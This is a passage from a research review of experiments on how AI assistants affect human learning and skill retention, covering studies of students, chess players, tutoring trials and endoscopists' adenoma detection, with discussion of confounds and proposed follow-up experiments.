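This is the only one of these trials that tested people after more than a week, but it may also have an attrition problem. Barcaui randomised 120 students, but the reported statistic, *t*(83), implies that the comparison included about 85. If the weaker students in the traditional group were more likely to drop out, that could account for part of the gap. We also can't tell from a difference on day 45 whether the ChatGPT group learned less initially or forgot faster. An additional test on the first day would distinguish between these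 explanations.

### Gains and null results

The clearest result in the other direction comes from *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026). In the experiment, 211 students at Middlebury College in Vermont had up to 35 minutes to learn about one of three topics (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay on it. The researchers allowed AI in some computer rooms and banned it in others, with two supervisors in each room. All the students then took a test without AI.

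Students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the control group's 56.3%, a gain of 0.28 standard deviations. Nearly all the students returned about a week later for a second unassisted test that nobody had told them about. The AI group was still 3.9 points ahead, or 0.21 standard deviations, although this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.068). The students also wrote a new essay without AI, and graders rated the AI group's essays 0.24 standard deviations higher. About 30% of the students with access never used the assistant, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

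Cheating makes the immediate gain less certain. Students in the AI group were more likely to admit breaking the rules, for example by consulting outside material during the test. Excluding everyone who admitted breaking the rules cuts the gain from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. But neither supervisors nor students reported any rule-breaking in the second session, so cheating on that test does not explain the later advantage.

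Other experiments have found benefits. *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning* summarises a laboratory experiment in which Fischer, Rau and Rilke gave some of 334 university students a GPT-4 tutor while they prepared for an economics exam. They report that the tutor improved learning without reducing the effort students put into reading. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unassisted work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones.

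Some experiments have detected no effect on learning. In 2025, Yizhou Fan and colleagues published an experiment with 117 people in which ChatGPT improved their essays. Aysa Fan reports that it made no detectable difference to knowledge gain, transfer or motivation. The people with ChatGPT did monitor their own work less, which the researchers called "metacognitive laziness". Even split into just two groups, a sample of 117 people can reliably reveal only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, so the experiment could have missed a smaller gain or loss.

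#### When good assisted scores point the wrong way

*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) found no average effect either, but its results show why assisted scores can mislead. In the larger part of the study, people played the end of a game of Othello, in which two players compete to cover a 64-square board with their discs. While playing, 111 people could consult an assistant that would reveal the best next move if asked, and another 100 had no assistant. Everyone then played two similar positions without help.

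The assistant raised the average score in the assisted game from 21.5 to 27.3 discs. In the later games, the people who had used it held only a quarter of a disc more than the others, a difference of 0.08 standard deviations that was not significant. They still rated their own success in those games higher than the others did.

Within the AI group, people who did better with help tended to do worse without it (a correlation of −0.31 among the 97 people who finished every game). Of the 29 people whom the researchers classed as successful in the assisted game, 11 (38%) also succeeded alone, compared with 45 (66%) of the 68 who were unsuccessful with help.

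One participant first asked the assistant "where?!" and then typed "now?" four times. This participant narrowly won the assisted game but averaged 24 discs without the assistant. Another asked about general strategy and never requested a move. This participant lost the assisted game badly and complained that the assistant was unhelpful, but then tied for the study's highest score without the assistant, with 36 discs.

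The correlation between people may arise because weaker players asked for more moves, which would raise their assisted scores without changing how well they played alone. It therefore doesn't show that the assistant harmed the people who did well with it.

### Answers, hints and explanations

Across these experiments, people who asked for finished work usually did worse alone than people who asked for explanations. In the second fraction experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had mainly used the assistant:

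| Main use of the assistant | People | Test problems solved | Test problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| Hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| None | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Control group, no assistant | 277 | 77% | 7% |

The people who asked for answers did significantly worse than each of the other groups, and they skipped significantly more problems than the control group or the people who asked for hints. But because people chose for themselves how to use the assistant, these results don't establish that hints are harmless and answers are not. The 37 people who ignored the assistant had much the same experience as the control group, yet they solved 89% of the problems instead of 77%. The assistant can't have taught them anything, so they were probably more able or more motivated to begin with, even though the three easy problems at the start had shown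 no significant difference between the groups. The same kind of difference could separate the people who asked for hints from those who asked for answers.

Shen and Tamkin sorted their programmers by how they used the assistant. Seven asked only about concepts and averaged 65% on the quiz. Four had the assistant write everything, finished fastest and averaged 39%. The lowest scores, averaging 24%, came from four people who repeatedly asked the assistant to find or fix their mistakes, even though they took the longest. Two people had the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood, and they averaged 86%. This suggests that a complete answer can be useful if the person works on it afterwards, but two people are far too few to establish that.

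In the Othello games, players who more often explained their thinking to the assistant did better alone (correlation 0.36). Those who more often asked for the next move did worse alone (−0.22) but better while they had help (0.38). Li and colleagues checked whether initial skill accounted for this pattern, using each player's first move and self-rated ability. These measures did not account for it, but they were also poor predictors of who would play well, so the check could have missed an important difference in skill.

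Contractor and Reyes found the same tendency among their students. Those who had the AI write for them handed in better essays at first, but their advantage was gone a week later. They made up only 9% of the AI users, probably six or seven people.

None of these experiments randomly assigned how much of the thinking a person did. Aysa Fan says the same of the wider literature, where researchers have randomised the kind of help on offer but not the user's share of the work. The agreement between studies makes it plausible that this share matters, but it is not strong evidence that persuading people who ask for answers to ask for hints instead would make them learn as much as those who already ask for hints.

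### Why the average effects differ

The effects below are differences in unassisted performance between people who had AI and people who did not, in standard deviations.

| Experiment | People tested | Task | Delay | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | 585 | Fractions | None | −0.20 |
| Liu and colleagues, third experiment | 168 | Reading | None | −0.42 |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 | New code library | Minutes | −0.74 |
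| Barcaui | About 85 | Facts about AI | 45 days | −0.68 |
| Li and colleagues | 211 | Othello | None | +0.08 |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 | Technical topic | Minutes | +0.28 |
| Contractor and Reyes | 205 | Technical topic | One week | +0.21 |

The length of the delay does not explain the pattern, since both immediate and delayed tests show losses as well as gains. The smallest trials had the largest losses. This may be due to selective publication, as in the feedback research, but there are too few trials to tell.

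What the assistant replaced may matter more. In the Trio experiment, it removed errors that people would otherwise have had to fix, and the quiz tested whether they could find errors. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, everyone had the same limited time, and students with AI spent less of it writing and more of it reading and searching for information, which prepared them for the test. But their later essays were also better, so help with writing did not prevent them from writing well alone.

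The incentives also differed. Contractor and Reyes told students from the start that they would have to demonstrate what they had learned, and gave them a lottery ticket for each correct test answer. Shen and Tamkin paid a flat fee and asked people to work quickly. Liu and colleagues told people that their pay did not depend on correct answers. People may learn from an assistant when they have a reason to, and otherwise use it to finish sooner. This is a guess, because the trials differ in many other ways, but it would be easy to test by varying the payment within one experiment. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) found in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* that school students who practised mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot did worse on a later exam, so a graded test at the end may not be enough by itself to make people learn.

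### Is this slacking?

Patients who slack with a robot do so without deciding to stop trying. Someone who types "answer?" has knowingly stopped trying to solve the problem, so the largest group in the second fraction experiment was not slacking in this sense. At least four other processes could produce a drop when the assistant is taken away.

#### Missed practice

The simplest explanation is that people with an assistant practised less. In the second fraction experiment, the control group attempted 11 problems by themselves just before the test. One of those problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, was also the first test problem. People in the control group had already worked it out, while people with the assistant may only have copied the answer, 11/20.

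If this is the whole explanation, the assistant kept people from improving but did not make them worse. The published results don't show whether it is. Between the easy problems at the start and the final test, the score of the people who asked for answers fell by 11 percentage points, while the control group's rose by one. But the test was harder than the starting problems, so practice may have helped the control group handle the added difficulty.

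Adding a third group would show whether the assistant harmed people's performance or only deprived them of practice. In the middle of the experiment, this group would do something unrelated, such as watch a film, with no fractions and no assistant. If the AI group did as well on the test as the film group, the assistant would only have deprived them of practice. If the AI group did worse, the assistant would have reduced their performance in some other way. That result still would not show deskilling, which researchers have looked for among physicians, because a few minutes of use is too short to reveal it.

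#### Changed expectations

Liu and colleagues suggest that an assistant changes how long people think a task should take. After people get a few answers within seconds, two minutes of arithmetic may feel unreasonably long. This would explain skipped problems better than missed practice would, although people also skip problems they can't solve.

To test whether people become impatient with unaided work after losing an AI assistant, researchers could ask them before each problem how long they expect it to take, and record how long they work before giving up. Researchers could also add a task that the assistant never helped with, such as unscrambling words. A general impatience with unaided work should make people give up sooner on this task too, whereas missed fraction practice should not affect it.

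#### Poor self-knowledge

Liu and colleagues' other explanation is that people who seldom work alone don't find out what they can do, and so give up on problems they could have solved. The Othello study provides some evidence that assistants distort self-assessment, since players who had used one later rated their success more highly without playing significantly better. But those players overrated themselves, and overconfidence does not obviously make people give up. Researchers could test whether people overestimate or underestimate themselves by asking them to predict their scores before the test and comparing the predictions with the results.

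#### A deliberate choice

People may also decide that a task isn't worth the effort. Delegating can make sense when someone wants only the result, and participants paid a flat fee have little reason to care about fractions. But the control group was paid the same fee, so indifference alone doesn't explain why the AI group did worse. The assistant must have either made it easier for indifferent participants to put in less effort during practice or made the work seem less worthwhile afterwards.

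Researchers could use a reward to test whether people who do worse after losing an AI assistant lack the skill or are choosing not to use it. The researchers would announce, only after removing the assistant, that each correct answer now earns a dollar. If these people then do as well as people who never had the assistant, they had been able to solve the problems but had chosen not to. If they still do worse, they probably lack the skill. Announcing the same reward before practice starts would instead test whether people use the assistant differently when they expect to need the skill.

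#### Gradual withdrawal of effort

Slacking could still affect people who intend to do the work themselves. They might ask for a hint after two minutes on one problem, after one minute on the next, and eventually before reading the question properly. Four programmers in the Trio experiment similarly began by asking the assistant one or two questions and ended by having it write all the code. They averaged 35% on the quiz. But they had limited time, so they may have decided to delegate rather than drifted into it.

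To detect slacking, researchers need a record of what the person does on every problem, much as Wolbrecht and colleagues measured how much of the arm's weight the robot carried. The person's share of mental work would be hard to express as a single number. Aysa Fan suggests recording it separately for planning, producing, monitoring, checking and correcting, because a person can hand over one of these and keep the others. Researchers could use as evidence how much time passes before the first request, what each request contains, and how the person changes the assistant's answer, but they would first have to show that these measures reflect thinking.

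Researchers could also remove the assistant without warning, as in the treadmill experiments, for single problems scattered through practice instead of only once at the end. If people are slacking, their effort on these problems should gradually decline, even among those who say they are trying to solve them alone.

How quickly people improve after the assistant is permanently removed could help separate the effects of reduced effort and missed practice. If errors renew mental effort as quickly as they renew effort in the treadmill model, people should start trying harder after their first few mistakes, and the part of the gap caused by reduced effort should close quickly. The part caused by missed practice should close only as fast as people learn. Three test problems are too few to measure either rate of improvement, but twenty or thirty of equal difficulty might be enough.

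## Experiments that limit, delay or charge for the AI's help

Designers can limit an assistant to hints, choose when it offers help, charge for each request, or have it comment only on work the person has already done. When researchers assign these restrictions at random, they can test whether the restrictions themselves change what people learn.

### The assistance dilemma

Developers of educational software faced this problem long before chatbots. In 2007, Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who worked on software tutors for school mathematics at Carnegie Mellon University, used the term *assistance dilemma* for the problem of deciding when to give a learner information and when to withhold it. Information saves the learner from long, fruitless searches, but the learner may read it without thinking. Someone who has to work out the next step usually remembers it better, but may get stuck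 or practise a mistake. Koedinger and Aleven argued that existing theories did not predict the best balance for a particular learner and task.

Their tutors offered a series of hints at each step. For the equation 3*x* + 5 = 20, the tutor might first ask how to get the term with *x* on its own, then suggest subtracting 5, and finally give the result, 3*x* = 15. Brookings' *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring* cites a 2016 review of 50 studies in which Kulik and Fletcher concluded that such software can match human tutoring.

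Another approach is to fade worked examples. The student first studies a complete solution to a problem such as 3*x* + 5 = 20. In the next problem, the student supplies the last step, in the one after that the last two steps, and so on until the student solves a whole problem alone. Renkl, Atkinson and colleagues found in 2002 that students who practised this way did better on similar problems than students who alternated between studying complete examples and solving whole problems. The benefit for less similar problems was less consistent.

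The reason to fade the examples is the *expertise reversal effect*, in which help that benefits beginners hinders more advanced learners. Kalyuga, Chandler and colleagues observed it in 2001 among trade apprentices. Studying worked examples was better than solving problems at first, but this advantage disappeared as the apprentices gained experience, and in one experiment it reversed. The usual explanation is that a beginner has too much to keep in mind at once, and the example reduces the load. A more advanced learner already knows the steps, so reading them takes up attention without adding anything. The challenge point framework makes a similar prediction about learning movements.

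Hints can also lead to *hint abuse*, in which students click through the hints without reading them until the last one gives the answer. Baker, Corbett and colleagues studied this in 2004 as part of what they called "gaming the system", which also included guessing systematically until the software accepted an answer. Students who often gamed the system scored substantially lower on a later test than students with similar prior knowledge who never did. This is only a correlation, but it shows that designers cannot assume students will use hints as intended. With an ordinary chatbot, students can get the answer without clicking through any hints first.

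### Hints instead of answers

The best-known test of a restricted chatbot took place at a high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, describes it in detail and is an earlier version of the paper mentioned in the previous section. Nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions that covered about 15% of the term's curriculum. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. Both the practice and the exam counted towards the pupils' grades.

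The researchers assigned each class to one of three kinds of practice. Control classes had only their textbooks and notes. A second group also had a chat assistant built on GPT-4, which usually gave the full solution when a pupil asked for it. The third group had the same model, but with instructions to ask for the pupil's own work before helping, start with as little information as possible, and never give the full solution. Teachers also gave it the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes.

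The average scores, adjusted for earlier grades and other differences, were:

| Practice condition | Practice score, with any help | Exam score, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28% | 32% |
| Open chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Hint-giving tutor | 65% | 32% |

Compared with the control group, the open chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The exam loss is about 0.2 standard deviations, close to the loss in the second fraction experiment by Liu and colleagues. The hint-giving tutor raised practice scores by 127% and had no detectable effect on exam scores.

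The tutor only prevented the harm, which isn't evidence that hints teach better than textbooks. Its estimated effect on the exam was slightly below zero, with a plausible range from a loss of about 9% to a gain of about 7%.

Pupils with the open chatbot did not realise they had learned less, and those with the tutor wrongly thought they had done significantly better on the exam.

#### Why the open chatbot did harm

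The two assistants differed in accuracy as well as in how much of the answer they revealed. When the researchers asked the open chatbot for the answer to each practice problem ten times, it was right only 51% of the time, so it might have harmed pupils by teaching them wrong methods.

Bastani and colleagues tested whether wrong methods learned from the chatbot explained the pupils' poor exam results. If so, pupils should have done especially badly on exam problems that matched the practice problems where the chatbot's reasoning was most often wrong. They did worse on those practice problems but not detectably worse on the matching exam problems. The chatbot's arithmetic errors, which a pupil following the solution could have caught, also lowered practice scores about as much as its faulty reasoning did. Both results suggest that many pupils were copying the chatbot's solutions without reading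 them.

The pupils' messages support this. Pupils most often asked the open chatbot simply for the answer. Those with the hint-giving tutor sent more messages, spent 13% longer with it, and more often tried an answer themselves or asked for a specific kind of help. This suggests that a more accurate chatbot would probably raise practice scores further but leave pupils with just as little reason to work through the solutions.

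It is less clear why the tutor did not improve exam scores. Its instructions allowed a hint to include the next step, so some pupils may have kept asking for hints until they had a full solution, as students did with older software. The exam also came straight after practice, so the experiment would have missed any benefit that appeared only later. The control pupils had just heard a teacher explain the topic and were practising with good materials, which may have given them most of what the tutor could offer.

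### Help on demand or at chosen moments

In the Turkish experiment, pupils decided when to ask for help, but the designer restricted what help they could get. *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* (Poulidis, Bastani and Bastani, 2025) describes a trial that varied whether people could ask at all. It followed 216 chess club members, all with at least a year of training, through 12 weeks of practice on a custom platform. Everyone received automatic tips at critical moments in a game. A randomly chosen group also had a button they could press for more help at any time.

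A button for AI help on demand made people play better during training games but worse when they later played without help. Players without the button improved by 64% and those with it by 30%, according to Poulidis's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* in INSEAD Knowledge. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* adds that the gap remained in tests weeks after training ended.

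Players with the button improved less partly because they completed 24% fewer training games. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, this would reduce a gain of 64% to about 49%. The rest of the drop, to 30%, would then come from learning less in each game. Many players said that pressing the button made winning feel less rewarding, which may explain why they played less.

Players pressed the button about five times per game in the first week and 11 times per game by the last. This rise resembles slacking, but the players were aware of it. One said, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on." Having the button did less harm to more motivated players. Greater chess skill did not reduce the harm, so advanced learners may need limits as much as beginners do.

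Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, reports that 40% of the players with the button chose no tips at all for future training, more than chose any other option. This makes sense if resisting the button takes effort. *Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) develops an economic model in which self-control takes effort, and shows that a tempting AI option can make a person worse off even if the person never uses it. But in the same model, AI can sometimes lead people to acquire more skill.

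The trial does not cleanly separate the effect of letting people choose when to get help from the effect of the help itself. According to *Research platform overview*, a description of the software, the automatic tips were alerts, while the button could reveal the solution. The group with the button therefore had stronger help as well as more control. A cleaner test would give both groups the same tips, but let one group choose when to get them and have the software choose for the other.

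Glessmer reports that both groups in the trial improved more than club members who had not taken part, so the trial does not show that AI training is worse than none. However, people who join a 12-week programme may be keener to improve than those who don't.

The harm was concentrated in positions that were difficult but within the player's ability. Help with trivial positions, or with positions far beyond the player, made little difference. If this pattern is causal, a designer could leave help available for very easy and very hard problems and restrict it for those in between. The software would then need a good estimate of what each person can do. Algorithms that choose help automatically try to estimate this.

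### Charging for help

Charging for help restricts people less than removing the help button, because those who really need help can still get it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of charging, using logic puzzles in which participants had to put six objects in order from five clues. Participants first solved puzzles alone for about eight minutes, then practised for 20 minutes, and finally solved more puzzles alone.

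During practice, two of the three groups could press a button that revealed the correct position of one randomly chosen object. A solved puzzle earned one point, worth 15 cents. Each request cost the low-price group 0.1 points (about 1.5 cents) and the high-price group 0.18 points (about 2.7 cents). The final analysis included 124 people.

| Group | Average requests | Gain in correct objects per minute | Seconds per puzzle in the final phase |
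|---|---|---|---|
| No help | – | 1.95 | 92 |
| High price | 3.33 | 1.66 | 87 |
| Low price | 6.67 | 1.32 | 112 |

The averages are in the order we would expect if cheap help reduces learning, but the evidence is weak. The differences in requests and in improvement are significant only under a lenient statistical test, which covers an effect in one direction and allows a 10% chance of a false positive. The low-price group was clearly slower in the final phase, but all three groups were about equally accurate. A higher price might therefore protect some speed, but the experiment doesn't suggest that it preserves the ability to solve the puzzles.

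Wu and colleagues also measured each person's *solo share*, the fraction of time spent on a puzzle before the first request for help, averaged over the practice puzzles. They estimated each person's underlying ability before and after practice from accuracy and speed. People with a higher solo share improved more. The number of requests had almost no relationship with improvement once the researchers accounted for initial ability.

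Someone who thinks for two minutes and then asks for three objects has done more independent work than someone who immediately asks for one. Charging for each request discourages the first person more than the second, although the first may be learning more. A short delay before help becomes available would encourage independent work more directly.

But people chose how much to work alone, and those who were picking up the puzzles quickly may have needed help later. The estimated relationship was also imprecise, and its plausible range reached almost to zero. Randomly assigning people to different delays would show whether waiting improves learning or just wastes their time.

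Prices may work differently outside the laboratory too. About 40% of the people who could buy help never did, even at the low price. These participants expected to be paid afterwards for solving more puzzles alone, and they knew each request for help reduced their earnings. A worker whose employer pays for the assistant has neither incentive to avoid asking for help.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

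Some designs require people to commit to an answer before they see what the AI recommends. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared this with other designs in an experiment where 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. In one version, people decided first and could then revise their choice. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the recommendation, and in a third, they had to click to see it.

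Together, these designs reduced *overreliance*, meaning how often people accepted a wrong recommendation, compared with showing only the recommendation and an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a company that selects features by user ratings would tend to remove the restrictions that work best. The designs' benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

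Reducing overreliance improves people's performance while they have the AI's help, but it does not show that they learned anything. Gajos and Mamykina (2022) tested for learning in three experiments with similar food choices. When people saw a recommendation and an explanation before choosing, they made better choices but showed no detectable learning. The result was the same when they chose first and saw both afterwards. They learned only in the third experiment, where the AI gave an explanation but no recommendation, and they had to use the explanation to decide for themselves.

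This is evidence against a simple rule that people should answer before the AI does. People can compare their guess with the AI's answer and move on without considering the reasons. If the AI gives only an explanation, they have to think about it to get any use from it. The result fits the Turkish experiment, where the tutor was instructed to ask for pupils' work first and to withhold the full solution, though that experiment cannot show which instruction mattered more.

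Requiring people to explain their answers before they get help may add some benefit. *How Adding Metacognitive Requirements in Support of AI Feedback in Practice Exams* (Ahmad, 2025) describes software that required students in a large biology course to explain their answer and state their confidence before it gave feedback. Students reported using the same habits in their real exams, and about 40% followed the software's references to the textbook. But Ahmad found no significant differences in scores, so the students' reports don't show that they learned more.

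### Comments on the person's own work

In another arrangement, the person does the task and the AI only evaluates the result, much as a coach gives feedback after a movement. The designer still has to decide how much feedback the AI should give.

*Directive, Metacognitive or a Blend of Both?* (Alsaiari, Baghaei and colleagues, 2025) tested three kinds of AI comment in a programming and design course with 329 students. The students wrote study materials for each other, such as multiple-choice questions, and received the comments before submitting their work. *Directive* comments told them what to change, such as making the wrong options more plausible. *Metacognitive* comments only asked them to reflect, for example on whether one option stood out from the rest. The third kind combined the two.

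Students revised their work after 21% of the directive comments, 12% of the metacognitive ones, which only asked reflective questions, and 27% of the combined ones. The difference between directive and combined comments was not significant, but students were clearly least likely to act on the metacognitive ones. Fan interprets this as novices failing to turn reflective prompts into action. If so, a tutor that only asks questions can withhold too much help, which is consistent with the assistance dilemma.

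However, the experiment did not compare novices with more experienced students, so the students who made no changes may not have been stuck. Alsaiari and colleagues suggest that some of them thought about the questions and reasonably decided to change nothing. The finished work was of similar quality in all three groups, which is consistent with this suggestion, but most drafts may already have been too good for comments to improve them much. The experiment also did not test how students performed without help.

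A larger comparison suggests that students may rarely use optional help, the opposite of the problem with the chess button. *Making AI-Generated Feedback Matter* (Alsaiari, Lodge and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of AI feedback across 13,037 students. The estimated probability that a student used the feedback was 14% when the software only displayed comments, 0.1% when students could choose to start a conversation with the AI, and 26% when the software prompted them to select suggestions, judge their relevance and discuss the ones they had selected.

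Chess players overused an optional button that saved them work, while these students almost completely ignored an optional conversation that added work. That difference in effort is one likely reason, so people who can choose their help may rely too much on help that replaces effort and not get enough of the help that requires it. But the three versions ran one after another with different groups of students, so changes in courses or attitudes to AI could explain part of the difference.

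#### An AI coach for difficult conversations

*Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) reports large gains from a design in which the person did all the practising. In the experiment, 968 people each had three four-minute text conversations in which they were asked to support an AI playing someone in trouble, such as a person who had lost a job. After each of the first two conversations, some received comments from an AI coach, some watched two short videos of a human coach, some got both, and a control group got neither.

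The researchers scored each conversation for helpful behaviour, such as acknowledging feelings, and subtracted points for unhelpful behaviour, such as giving unwanted advice. Compared with the control group, scores rose by 0.98 standard deviations with the AI coach, 0.55 with the videos and 1.26 with both. People wrote their replies in these conversations without the coach, and they rarely copied complete phrases it had suggested earlier.

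The videos lasted about a minute and a half in total but had more than half the effect of the AI coach. Much of the gain may therefore have come from learning what the researchers considered a good reply, which a person can pick up quickly without much practice. The coach also taught the same six behaviours that the scoring rewarded. People outside the experiment tended to prefer the higher-scoring conversations, so the scores reflected something readers value. However, using a different AI model to play a different person is still a limited test of transfer.

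All the conversations took place in one session, so the experiment did not measure retention. A delayed test would be especially useful because the coach commented after every practice conversation, and according to the guidance hypothesis, feedback that frequent may weaken retention.

Feedback may be especially valuable for this skill because people are poor judges of their own performance. After their conversations, 87% of participants said they had shown understanding quite a bit or very much, while the AI raters judged that 9% had. Without feedback, they could have kept repeating the same mistakes as they practised. In the control group, which practised without feedback, only 3% improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 22% of those with the AI coach.

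### Three tutor trials with different results

Short experiments can isolate one feature of an assistant, but schools and universities adopt whole products and use them for months. Of three trials of AI tutors reported in 2026, one found a gain, one found little difference and one found a loss.

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in Sierra Leone of Guided Learning, a tutoring mode of its Gemini assistant. The trial included 1,763 junior secondary pupils in 48 mathematics classrooms. Half the classrooms used the tutor, according to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry. Google asked their teachers to build it into half of each week's lessons for eight weeks, or 12 hours in total. Mathematics results in these classrooms were 0.26 standard deviations higher than in the others. The estimate is less precise than it would be if the researchers had assigned pupils individually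 instead of by classroom, and its plausible range is about 0.03 to 0.49.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a study of 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Pupils who used Khan Academy, an online learning platform, with an AI tutor made small gains, similar to those of pupils who used it without the tutor. Most pupils seldom opened the tutor.

*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* compared sections of the same courses taught by 30 instructors at a US university. Final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in sections with access to an AI tutor.

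#### Differences in use

Low use is enough to explain the Tennessee result. If a tutor raised regular users' scores by 0.3 standard deviations, but only one pupil in ten used it regularly, the average would rise by just 0.03. A trial could easily miss an effect that small. The result is therefore weak evidence about how working with the tutor every week affects a pupil.

In Sierra Leone, 69% of pupils engaged with the tutor, more than Google had expected. But the amount of use cannot explain the university result in the same way. A tutor that nobody opens should leave grades unchanged, so if the estimate is right, either students' use of the tutor or some change in the course that came with it must have lowered grades.

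#### Differences in teaching

Use may have been high in Sierra Leone because teachers scheduled the tutor into lessons and were present while pupils worked. Pupils in that setting have less opportunity to ignore the tutor or to use it just to finish homework. In Tennessee, the tutor was one click away, as the paper's title puts it, and having to click apparently deterred most pupils.

Teacher involvement also makes the Sierra Leone result harder to interpret, because planning lessons around a new tool can change how a teacher explains a topic or how much time pupils spend practising. The trial measured the combined effect of the tool and any such changes, so the benefit may not appear when a pupil uses Gemini alone at home. The university's tutor was also part of its courses, so making a tutor part of a course does not guarantee a gain.

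#### Differences in design

Guided Learning is meant to help pupils work through a problem, like the hint-giving tutor in Turkey. According to Google's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, pupils used it to build understanding, not just to get answers, in over 90% of conversations. In contrast, pupils usually asked the open chatbot in Turkey for answers. But Google developed Guided Learning and helped to run the trial, and a count of conversations does not show that the hints caused the gain.

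The Turkish tutor also gave hints and produced no gain, so hints alone cannot explain the difference. Pupils in Sierra Leone may have gained because they spent more time with the tutor, about 12 hours of lessons compared with only part of four 90-minute sessions in Turkey. A tutor may also add more where pupils would otherwise have less individual help, although neither trial tested this.

*Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026), a separate account of the Sierra Leone trial from Google DeepMind, reports that stronger pupils gained most. The expertise reversal effect would lead us to expect beginners to gain more. The weakest pupils may find a chat tutor hardest to use, because it requires them to read well and describe what they don't understand. The original experiments on the effect also used "beginner" to mean someone new to the task, not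 someone behind the rest of the class.

The three trials differ in pupils' age, country, subject and product, so comparing their averages cannot show which explanation is right. Researchers could separate the effects of use, teaching and design by giving many classes the same AI tutor and randomly varying whether teachers schedule time for it and whether it gives full answers on request. If scheduled time produced gains only in classes whose tutor withheld answers, both the scheduling and the restriction would matter. If it produced equal gains with either version of the tutor, the teacher's plan would matter more than the restriction.

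## Observations of skill where AI is already in use

Most people in the experiments described so far were learning something new, and none used AI for more than a few months. To find out whether experts lose skills they already have, researchers have to study people who use AI or older automation in their daily work.

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey of US health-care workers in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. This shows that the concern is common, but not that anyone has lost a skill. People often misjudge their own abilities, as the Turkish pupils did after practising with a chatbot, and a physician may worry because of news reports rather than anything they have noticed at work.

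### The colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the patient's bowel and looks for growths. Some growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, so doctors remove them. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI software can help by marking suspicious areas on the screen as the camera passes them.

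In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The centres were in a randomised trial in which the software switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the researchers could see how doctors performed without help during a period when they regularly had it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

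In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without the software. The plausible range for this drop of 6 percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5, and the drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

The doctors also did 734 examinations with the software in those later months and found adenomas in 25.3% of them. The software seems to have helped, since this rate was higher than in their unassisted examinations from the same months, but it was no higher than in their earlier unassisted examinations. Budzyń and colleagues point out that randomised trials may exaggerate the benefit of such software because the doctors in the comparison group may have become worse by using it on other days.

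#### Other explanations

The low rate with the software also suggests that the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which allowed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger, and the researchers adjusted for age only by whether patients were under 60. They also did not know why 37% of the patients had been referred.

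In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the extra work may also have left the doctors tired or with less time for each patient. Osmani also doubts that people with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

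The drop was also uneven. The detection rate of the five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate of the 14 male doctors fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be due to chance. The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest drops. The women and these two centres may have fallen furthest because they started with an unusually good three months, which tends to be followed by more ordinary ones. This would explain the overall drop only if the doctors as a whole had also started with an unusually good period.

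If the software did cause the drop, the doctors may have been slacking. Someone used to seeing suspicious areas marked may search less carefully without having forgotten what an adenoma looks like. In an experiment by Troya and colleagues, doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen with AI help. In the treadmill model, larger errors restore a person's effort, but a doctor who misses an adenoma usually doesn't find out. Less careful searching could therefore continue on days without the software. Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel, which would have given some indication of their effort.

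In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that doctors may have shifted their effort rather than reduced it. With software to detect adenomas, doctors might concentrate on bringing the whole bowel lining into view. This would be a reasonable division of labour, but it should have raised the detection rate when the software was on, and that rate was no higher than before the software was introduced.

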